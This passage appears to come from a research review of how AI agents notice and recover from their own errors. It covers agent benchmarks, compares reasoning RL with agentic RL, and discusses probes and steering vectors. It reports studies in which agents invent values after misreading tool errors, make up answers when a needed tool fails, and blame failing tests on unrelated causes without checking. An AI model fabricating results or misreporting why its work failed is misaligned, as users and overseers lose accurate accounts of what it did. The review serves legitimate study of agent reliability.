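| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 26.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 96.6% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% | 94.9% |

Early errors often led to later failures. Agents got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. The gap was almost as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, so task difficulty doesn't explain it. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

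In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent showed no sign of noticing the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Because the agent noticed errors so rarely, even repairing every error it noticed would barely lengthen a run, according to the horizon formula given earlier.

But the benchmark counts only the errors left when a stage ends, so 5% is not the share of all their errors that these agents notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, fixes 80 before it declares the stage finished, and later notices one of the remaining 20. It has noticed 81% of its errors, but its score on this measure is 5%. The remaining errors are the ones its own checks were least able to find. This may also be why Claude Opus 5.5 scores hardly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro in the last column despite passing far more first stages. A stronger agent may catch more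 errors as it works and leave only those that are hardest for it to find.

The figure shows that an error is unlikely to be found once an agent has moved on. Agents seldom looked for earlier errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, whether or not the previous stage had failed.

The agent often had the information that would have exposed its errors. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests addressed every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34, a specification the agent had already received stated the missed behaviour outright. In another 12, the behaviour followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the code the agent started with.

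The agents' tests missed these errors largely because the agents had based both the tests and the code on the same misunderstandings. An agent that misreads a specification will write the wrong code and then a test that checks for the wrong result. The agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. That is hardly better than the 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%.

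In the maths problems used in reasoning RL, a model can check its answer by substituting it back into the original equation, which its mistake hasn't changed. A coding agent often has to write the check itself, and that check can repeat the mistaken assumptions behind its code. Reasoning RL may therefore teach a model to check its work without teaching it to find a check that doesn't depend on its own assumptions.

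A failing test did not always lead to a repair either. The agent's last test failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or already broken, but it had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

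### How often agents recover in ordinary runs

*When to Intervene?* reports much more favourable results. It identified 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using desktop programs and websites, and the agents recovered from 725 of them. The recovery rate was 54.8% on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks, and recovery typically took two or three steps.

These rates are much higher than FeatureArc's, partly because they include errors that agents fix right away. For example, an agent that clicks on the wrong field often notices in the next screenshot, and this counts as an error with a quick recovery. FeatureArc leaves out errors that an agent fixes before the end of a stage. Together, the two studies suggest that agents catch many errors almost immediately but very few of those they miss at first.

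In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing its error. For example, one agent kept switching between two product pages after it had all the information it needed, then eventually chose the right product without ever mentioning the loop. A test that required agents to acknowledge their errors would miss recoveries like this.

The study also looked at whether recovering from one error helps agents recover from the next. After a successful recovery, agents recovered from 56.8% of later errors in the same run. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors when the type was the same as before and 47.5% when it was different.

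This comparison doesn't show that agents learn from their first recovery, because it selects for easy errors. A later error of the same type is a kind that the agent has just shown it can fix. For later errors of a different type, the recovery rate is slightly below the 51.7% for all errors, so there is no sign that one recovery makes an agent generally better at recovering for the rest of its run.

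In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents working through a command line. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. This supports the second premise, because many of those runs would presumably have failed if the agent had never corrected anything.

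In the failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which they saw no successful correction (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's directory, but the command silently failed. The agent took the lack of output for success and built an entire website in the wrong place. It received the first error message at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the agent was not in a repository.

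Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with a signal, agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Ignoring a signal may have caused some of the failures, but the failed runs were probably also on harder tasks, where error messages are less clear.

Some agents noticed that something was wrong but still made no progress. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after the point where a run could no longer succeed. These agents had trouble finding the cause, so doubting their work more readily would not have been enough.

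### Keeping a belief despite contrary evidence

An agent can also change its actions without changing the belief behind them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, evidence of the original error appeared before the failure. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Agents acted on it in only seven. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

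These counts exaggerate how badly agents use evidence, because the sample includes only failed runs. In each run, the analysis traced an error that led to the final failure, so it could hardly have found errors the agents had fully repaired.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) also included successful runs. Agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B were given tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the researchers annotated 619 of the runs step by step. In 68%, the agent at least once obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and it revised a belief because evidence had contradicted it in only 26%.

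Not all of these cases are failures to correct errors, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and one unused result in a long run may do no harm. Agents ignored results most often on tasks with a fixed procedure (82% of runs), where an unused result may matter least, but they still did so in 60% of runs on tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. A language model labeled the runs from their transcripts, so the labels miss any change of mind that an agent did not express. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) likewise reports that an agent that only planned its work did not explicitly revise its beliefs on its own.

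The tests included a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the results are not limited to older kinds of model. Science News, however, writes that nobody had yet tested agents built on reasoning models in this way.

Ríos-García and colleagues also measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions about each field. This ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model could explain, while the harness accounted for 1.5%. Yet the stronger models tested hypotheses and revised beliefs in much the same pattern as the weaker ones. With only three models, this is weak evidence that better reasoning helps agents for reasons other than better error correction.

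In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found a similar weakness in current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. They gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in cells and data files containing the answers. They then either removed the evidence from the files or changed it to support a different answer. In one run, the agent said the gene it needed was not in the dataset, then gave that gene as its answer.

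When the evidence was missing, agents reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question. In 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer, but they had little alternative because they had to choose one of the options. Adding an option for insufficient data cut the credit the Claude Code agents earned for the original answer by more than half.

Reversing the evidence is a better test because the data then support a different option. The Claude agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs. On the ten questions about particular genes, they did so in 58% of runs when they could see the genes' names and in 93% when Zhang and Li replaced the names with codes. So the agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes often seems to have overridden what the data showed.

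Agents can abandon an earlier wrong answer when they are shown the right one. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and put the wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. They then supplied passages containing the right answer. For three of the four models, accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than with the same passages and no earlier answer. For the fourth, Nemotron, it was 16.1 points lower.

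Correcting the answer was harder when the models had to search for the evidence. When Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of the first search results, the two agents they tested opened a page with the decisive passage in fewer than half their runs. When they put the passage directly into the context, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, but Nemotron did so in only 21 of 52. In 19 of its runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was usually right. Its main problem was resuming and finishing the task, the last of the five steps of recovery.

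### Measuring each part of recovery

A single success score doesn't distinguish between these failures. Zhang and Li's Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also answered 83% correctly without any data. When Zhang and Li counted an answer only if the agent also responded to missing evidence and followed reversed evidence, the score fell to 41%. This stricter measure also changed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100% of the original questions correctly but scored 31% on the stricter measure, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and scored 56%.

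The same can happen with error recovery. Suppose one agent notices 90% of its mistakes and repairs half of those, while another notices half and repairs 90% of those. Both recover from 45% of their mistakes and have the same horizon. If training then teaches each agent to notice half of the mistakes it used to miss, the first agent's horizon grows by about 5% and the second's by about 70%. Someone who knew only their success scores could not have predicted this difference.

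To separate the parts, researchers can plant an error in a copy of an agent's saved state, much as in the tests on text. Each model then continues several times from that copy and several times from a clean one. The repeated runs matter because even runs without a fault often end differently from one another, as Kraishan found.

| Quantity | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | How often the agent reports the error or investigates it, such as by reopening the file | Counting only what the agent says misses silent noticing |
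| False alarms | How often it does the same in the copy without an error | The environment may have real problems of its own, which the agent is right to report |
| Replanning | How often its next action differs from the failed one | A different action may be no better, and a simple retry sometimes works |
| Repair | How often it restores a correct state once it knows of the error | Success on the whole task also depends on the remaining work |
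| Spoiled work | How often a false alarm leads it to damage something correct | The damage may not show up until later |

Repair is hard to measure when agents rarely notice their errors, because few cases remain to study, only 50 in FeatureArc. One solution is to tell the agent about the error. Wang and colleagues describe four levels of user help in their benchmark: the user may say nothing about earlier stages, say only whether a stage passed, point out what is failing, or explain how to fix it. Their published results cover only the first level. Running the same failed stages at all four levels would show where recovery fails. An agent that succeeds as soon as it hears that a stage failed had trouble noticing the error, while one that succeeds only when the user points out the faulty behaviour had trouble locating the cause.

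The same procedure would make the proposed comparison between a base model and a copy given only reasoning RL more informative. If the training improved only the copy's ability to notice errors, the copy should do better when the user says nothing, and its advantage should disappear once the user tells both models about the error. If the training only made the copy better at programming, its advantage should grow when the user reports the error, because both models could then attempt every repair.

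## Comparing reasoning training with agent training as sources of error recovery

Comparing a base model with a copy given only reasoning RL would show whether reasoning training improves an agent's recovery. But developers usually give their models agentic RL too, so researchers also need to know whether agentic RL teaches the same skill and whether each kind of training makes the other more useful. To find out, they would need four versions of one base model: one with neither, one with only reasoning RL, one with only agentic RL and one with both. They would start every version from the same saved error states and count how often each recovers.

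### What the four versions could show

This table uses invented numbers. Each is the share of error states from which a version recovers.

| Invented result | Neither | Reasoning RL | Agentic RL | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| No transfer | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Complementarity | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

If recovery skills transfer fully, a model learns everything about recovery from reasoning RL that it would learn from agentic RL, so a model trained with one gains nothing from the other. If none of them transfer, reasoning RL makes no difference, whether or not the model also gets agentic RL.

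The two kinds of training can complement each other if one mainly helps a model notice errors and the other mainly helps it repair them. Suppose the base model notices 40% of its errors and repairs half of those, so it recovers from 20%. Agentic RL raises the share of errors noticed to 80%, and reasoning RL raises the share of noticed errors repaired to 75%. Reasoning RL then raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points on its own, but by 20 points when added to agentic RL. According to the horizon formula, it lengthens a run by 14% in the first case and by 50% in the second. A test that left out agentic RL would therefore greatly underestimate how much reasoning training helps the agents that developers release.

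The experiment needs several controls. Every version needs some training in writing tool calls, or those without agentic RL may fail only because they get the syntax wrong. The error states should come equally from all four versions, so that no version is tested mainly on its own kind of mistake. Each version should attempt the tasks from a clean start too, as in the simpler comparison of two models. The version with both kinds of training has had more training overall, so researchers should also compare it with a version given twice as much agentic RL.

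Versions trained from one base model have the same size and pretraining, but the result may still depend on what that size and pretraining are. If the pretraining data included reasoning models' chains of thought and records of agent runs, even the version with neither kind of RL will have learned something from them, which would shrink the gaps between versions. The studies closest to this design used models of four to eight billion parameters, and transfer may work differently in much larger ones.

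### Agentic RL on top of a reasoning model

The most direct evidence on agentic RL comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, which compared Qwen3-4B before and after this training. In two of its tasks, the researchers could score single actions. In DeepCoder-MT, the model submits a program, sees the results of unit tests and revises it, and each program is scored by the share of tests it passes. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid to reach a goal, and the researchers could calculate exactly how good each move was given the turns remaining.

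They collected states from the middle of runs, half from the original model and half from the trained one, and sampled 16 next actions from each model in every state. They then inserted an error at the preceding step and repeated the comparison.

| Result | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states in which the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Error states in which the trained model acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
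| Original model's success from error states | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success from error states | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Better recovery is often hard to distinguish from better performance at every step, but here the difference was visible. In ordinary states, the trained model's actions were on average no better than the original's and, if anything, slightly worse. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward per run rose by 0.331, while the average score per action fell by 0.097. The trained model's advantage also appeared mainly in the later part of a run, when there had been more time for something to go wrong.

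However, the inserted errors were simple. In FrozenLake, they were random moves that took the model further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model edited the program until it passed fewer tests. The researchers describe both as proxies. A model in FrozenLake can recover without noticing its bad move, by finding the best route from its current position. In DeepCoder-MT, unit tests reveal failures, and the model practised revising failing programs in training. The experiment therefore shows that agentic RL improves repair, but it hardly tests whether the model notices errors without an external signal.

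The faulty tool calls in the test described earlier came from real runs. The model trained with agentic RL corrected 79 of the 191 calls on its next action, while the original model corrected 52, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not support, while the original repeated the mistake. However, the trained model failed to correct most of the calls.

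The implications for transfer depend on the starting model. The researchers call Qwen3-4B the "base model", but it is a finished model, already trained to reason at length. Alibaba publishes the version without that training separately, as Qwen3-4B-Base. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the 4B model learned to reason mainly by imitating larger Qwen3 models that had been trained with reasoning RL. The study therefore compares a model with reasoning training to one with both reasoning and agent training.

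Agentic RL still raised success from error states by 13 to 16 points in Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason. This counts against full transfer. Reasoning training may still have helped, since the model might have recovered from even fewer errors without it. The result also doesn't show what the model would have gained from reasoning RL of its own instead of imitation.

### The cost of relying on recovery

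The trained model's advantage depended on how many turns it had. The researchers told each model its turn limit and counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before agentic RL | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before agentic RL | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
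| BFCL (tool calls) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, agentic RL did not improve success on any task and lowered it on DeepCoder-MT. The drop was larger for Qwen3-8B, from 42.8% to 31.5%. The DeepCoder-MT tasks were still solvable with fewer turns, because a model can in principle solve each one with its first program.

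We would expect this if the training taught recovery, because recovery takes extra turns. The reward may also have encouraged the model to rely on recovery. A program that passes on the ninth turn receives the same reward as one that passes on the first, so training put little pressure on the model to get its first attempt right. Kumar and colleagues saw the opposite in their self-correction experiments, where the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. In both cases, RL strengthened the strategy that was rewarded.

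A different training method, BudgetMix, largely removed the trade-off. It varies the turn limit from task to task during training and shows the model how many turns it has left. On DeepCoder-MT, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 38.1% of tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them, better than both the original model and the one trained in the usual way. Its actions in ordinary states also improved, so a model can learn to recover without becoming more careless.

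### Reasoning RL tested on agent tasks

Models that have had reasoning RL but no agent training are harder to find. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) created one by giving Qwen3-4B-Base RL on maths problems alone. They gave two other copies the same maths training plus practice at Sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One copy earned a reward for winning, and the other for each move that a solving program would also have chosen. They then tested all the models on ALFWorld and WebShop, which none had practised.

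| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial-credit score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Maths | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Maths and games, rewarded for winning | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Maths and games, rewarded for each move | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

Maths training alone raised success on ALFWorld by about ten percentage points and more than doubled the partial-credit score on WebShop. So reasoning RL can help an agent that has had no agentic RL, although the model still failed almost nine in ten ALFWorld tasks and nearly every WebShop task.

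Part of this improvement is probably unrelated to error correction. Before any RL, the model answered only 7.0% of questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Maths RL raised its score to 35.5%. If the original model also wrote unusable commands in ALFWorld, learning to respond in the required form would have improved its results there without making it any better at recovery. Some initial practice with tool calls would avoid this problem in the four-version experiment.

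The results for the games are also difficult to attribute to recovery. When the reward was for winning, the model had to play on from its own bad moves, but this practice did not improve its success on ALFWorld beyond what maths alone had achieved. The copy rewarded for each move did better, but it seldom had to play from a bad position during training, because it proposed four moves at each turn and the game continued with one of the best. Its gain is therefore more likely to have come from better single moves than from recovery.

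Yuan and colleagues also found that gains from agentic RL do not always carry over to other agent tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on airline and retail tasks from the customer service benchmark τ²-bench. When they rewarded only the outcome, the model's success rate on new airline tasks rose from 26.1% to 34.8%, but its success rate on telecom tasks fell from 20.2% to 13.5%. Since training on some customer service tasks can hurt performance on others, we should not assume that training on algebra will reliably help.

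### Agent training tested on maths and science

If correcting errors is a general skill, agent training should also improve reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method that teaches a model to judge actions. At each step of a successful expert run, the model is given the expert's action and an alternative proposed by the untrained model. It reasons about both and earns a reward if it picks the expert's.

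After training Qwen3-8B in this way on ALFWorld alone, Liu and colleagues tested it on maths and science questions. Its score rose from 86.9% to 87.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 51.5% to 53.4% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains, about four more correct answers on each test, are weak evidence of transfer because the original model's scores varied by about as much from one run to the next (standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.9 points). Qwen3-8B had already had extensive reasoning training, which left less room for improvement.

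Imitation had a clearer but harmful effect. Training the model to copy the expert's ALFWorld actions lowered its GPQA-Diamond score to 44.6%. Adding RL afterward brought it back to 52.4%.

A further experiment tested resistance to bad reasoning more directly. The researchers had each model choose the better action in 400 new pairs from ALFWorld under three conditions. In one condition, they began the model's reasoning with a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action.

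| Condition | Original Qwen3-8B chose correctly | Trained model chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned freely | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| Chose without reasoning | 46.3% | 80.8% |
| Started from a wrong argument | 2.3% | 50.8% |

The wrong argument removed 95% of the original model's accuracy but only 41% of the trained model's. This resembles the recovery tests with planted errors, but the trained model may have lost less accuracy simply because it had learned more about ALFWorld. It usually chose the right action without any reasoning. The original model did no better than chance even when it reasoned freely, so it had little basis for rejecting the argument. The result therefore doesn't show that training made the model better at checking arguments.

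Learning to judge actions did improve the results of later agent training. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B models trained by imitation and then RL, with and without this stage beforehand. The stage raised success on ALFWorld from 94.3% to 96.2% and the average score on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, from 30.5 to 34.6. Using the same amount of extra training for ordinary RL instead lowered the results to 90.0% and 20.1, so longer training alone does not explain the benefit.

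Two of the published runs suggest how recovery might contribute. A model trained only to imitate experts tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, failed, and repeated the action more than 30 times. The model with all three stages of training failed three times to leave a spoon on a table, then recognised that it was still at the sink and walked to the table. But these are single runs on different tasks, and the small gain on ALFWorld could equally come from choosing better actions in the first place.

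### RL and imitation when tools fail

Ross's driving network suggests that RL should teach recovery better than imitating successful runs. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in agents that used 12 tools to answer questions about places, such as how far apart they were or what a ticket cost. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that does not write long chains of thought, one on correct runs and the other with agentic RL. They then broke one tool at a time, so that it returned either an error message or an empty result, and provided another tool that could do the same job.

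The table shows averages over three tools. The switching score is 1 if the agent changes tools after the first error message, about 0.37 if it repeats the failed call once, and lower if it repeats the call more than once.

| Training | Normal accuracy | Share kept after error messages | Share kept after empty results | Switching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29% | 76% | 67% | 0.57 |
| Imitation | 82% | 67% | 67% | 0.08 |
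| Agentic RL | 91% | 74% | 68% | 0.37 |

The RL-trained agent handled error messages better than the imitation-trained agent, but handled empty results hardly any better. This fits the distinction between loud and quiet errors. The shares kept are higher than the actual recovery rates, because some questions don't require the broken tool.

The untrained model was the most likely to switch tools on average, although it was far less accurate. RL preserved more of this tendency than imitation did, but did not increase it. For the ticket-price lookup tool, the switching score fell from 0.38 after 80 steps of RL to 0.15 after 280. In training, tools returned an error when the agent misused them, but did not break down when called correctly. As the agent adapted to these dependable tools, it had less reason to learn to replace one.

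The agents differed most when the error message named the replacement tool. The RL-trained agent nearly always changed tools promptly, with scores above 0.86. The imitation-trained agent's scores were close to zero, and in some runs it treated the error message as a successful result and invented the value it needed to continue.

When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, the RL-trained agent often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that this happened because every training problem had a solution and the agent was rewarded for producing it. Reasoning RL usually works the same way, so it could teach a model to look for another approach without teaching it when to stop.

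### Practising recovery directly

If exposure to failure is what matters, imitation should also work when the examples contain failures. Lv and colleagues tested this by replacing 30% of their correct runs with altered ones. Some contained unexpected messages followed by the right correction, some ended with the agent giving up after an unrecoverable failure, and some had reworded tool names and descriptions. The table shows how well the agent used a replacement tool named in an error message, and how often it declined to answer when no tool could do the job.

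| Altered runs included in training | Accuracy when told to use another tool | Declined when no tool could do the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% below normal | 0.2% |
| Unexpected messages only | 3% below normal | 1.7% |
| Unrecoverable failures only | 37% below normal | 99.2% |
| All three kinds | 5% below normal | 99.6% |

Imitation was therefore enough to teach both skills, but each had to be taught separately. An agent trained to act on corrective messages still almost never gave up when it should, and one trained to give up was still poor at following corrections. Practice with one kind of failure did not help with another, even in the same environment, so it did not produce the general habit of checking that the third premise depends on. RL on a wider range of tasks might produce it.

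Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained recovery on a much larger scale. They built 557 simulated environments and made their tools fail in ways copied from 24,510 real error messages. They had nine models attempt the tasks, then compared matching successful and failed runs to derive 1,170 recovery rules, each linking a typical mistake in an environment to a correction. Next, they restored failed runs to the point just before the first mistake and had Qwen3-8B continue with the relevant rule in its context. They kept the continuations that succeeded and trained the model to produce them without the rule. Other training examples had the model restart a failed task from the beginning or respond to a correction from a user. A final stage of RL mixed normal runs with ones in which tools failed.

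On AgentNoiseBench, which adds faulty tool results and confusing user messages to two existing benchmarks, the overall score rose from 12.3 to 29.1. Much of this gain is general improvement, because the model also did far better without these problems. A better measure of recovery is how much of its normal success rate the model keeps when tools fail. The table includes EnvScaler, which also started from Qwen3-8B and trained in simulated tool environments, but without the recovery material.

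| Model | τ²-bench, normal | τ²-bench, faulty tools | Share kept | VitaBench, normal | VitaBench, faulty tools | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 14.1% | 54% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 29% |
| EnvScaler | 37.9% | 20.8% | 55% | 15.8% | 5.0% | 32% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1% | 38.4% | 62% | 17.5% | 9.4% | 54% |

EnvScaler's training made the agent more successful but barely changed the share of its success that it kept when tools failed. Agent-Reflex increased that share on both benchmarks. These shares are rough because the benchmark scores runs with faults more strictly and the VitaBench percentages are small. Still, they suggest that training can make an agent much more capable without making it much more resilient, and that resilience improves when training includes failures.

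Dong and colleagues also retrained the model without each component in turn. Scores fell most when they left out the examples in which the agent continued from its own mistakes. The average score under faults and confusing messages dropped from 45.9 to 41.3 on τ²-bench and from 12.3 to 8.9 on VitaBench. Leaving out the restarts or the user corrections lowered scores less.

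## Looking for a shared mechanism inside the model

Training experiments show which kinds of practice improve recovery, but not whether reasoning RL and agentic RL strengthen the same internal components. To find out, researchers examine a model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) and test how changing them affects its behavior.

### What each method can prove

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe turns this list, h, into a probability, such as the probability that the model's answer is wrong:

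P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Steering changes the list instead of reading it, by adding a direction v with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations at points where the model shows a behaviour, such as backtracking, and subtracting the average at other points. They can also disable a component by setting its output to zero.

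| Method | What a positive result shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about errors | The probe may read something that merely accompanies errors, such as a hard problem |
| Steering vector | A push along this direction changes the behaviour | A strong push in any direction may disturb the model, so random directions are a necessary comparison |
| Disabling a component | The behaviour depends on this component | The component may do other work too, or others may take over from it |

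A signal that a probe can read need not be one that the model uses.

### Error signals that models don't fully use

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought wherever a model began a new attempt or check. Another language model judged whether the intermediate answer in each piece was right, and the researchers trained probes to predict that judgement from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the piece. The usual score for such probes is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, while most of the probes scored above 0.7, and one for a 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on competition maths.

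The researchers then stopped an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning once the probe rated an intermediate answer at least 85% likely to be right. The model used 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. Without the early stop, it had often kept checking answers that could already be identified as right from its activations. The model may use this information in other ways, but it does not fully use it when deciding whether to stop.

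Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to use an error signal to improve answers. Their probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a small Qwen model's maths solution was wrong. The model rated its own confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Part of the probe's success came from recognising hard problems, but on problems that the model solved only some of the time, the average error score was still higher for wrong attempts (0.48) than for right ones (0.28). A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed no reliable difference of this kind, although only 14 of its problems had mixed results.

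None of four attempts to use the signal helped much. Removing the error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and asking the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy by three points. Copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt cut the small model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal.

That conclusion is too strong for error correction, because removing a model's internal signal that it is wrong would not supply the right answer. A more relevant experiment would strengthen that signal and measure whether the model checked its work more often.

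Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, came closer to testing this. They had Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, answer trivia questions without a chain of thought, judge whether its answer was right, and then answer again. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the activations at the line break right after the answer predicted this verdict better than the model's stated confidence did. The model computes these activations before it processes the request to judge, so they already contain some evaluation of the answer.

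When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break also restored the model's ability to detect errors, so the signal affects the verdict in this setting. But the model gave a verdict only because the researchers asked for one, whereas a reasoning model or an agent has to determine when to check. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to trigger backtracking, but their experiments did not test this.

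### What reasoning training adds to a base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They collected the distilled model's chains of thought and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. To get a direction, they averaged the model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average. They then ran the same text through the base model and calculated a second direction in the same way.

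The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, with about the same effect as adding the distilled model's own direction. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. It seems that the base model already represented something that precedes backtracking, and that training taught the model to respond to it by backtracking.

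It isn't clear what the direction represents. It does not directly promote the word "wait", and it is active through much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking in the steering tests by counting two words, so they would have missed any backtracking that the base model expressed in other words. They also studied only one reasoning model, which learned to reason by imitation rather than RL.

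In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of training. They sorted each thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step and, for each kind, learned a steering vector to make the base model produce it. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the thinking model processes it too. The base model continues on its own unless the two models predict different next tokens. When they do, the hybrid uses the thinking model's activations to determine which kind of step is due, and steers the base model towards it with the matching vector.

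The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for some of the nine pairs of models. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base model and the thinking model that the hybrid closed.

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
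| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | Imitation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained only with RL and about 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. Both the timing and the directions of the vectors matter. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the hybrids for two RL-trained models closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models.

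However, the thinking model contributes more than timing. It also chooses the kind of step, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce its next tokens. Because the hybrid uses all the kinds of step together, the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from checking or backtracking.

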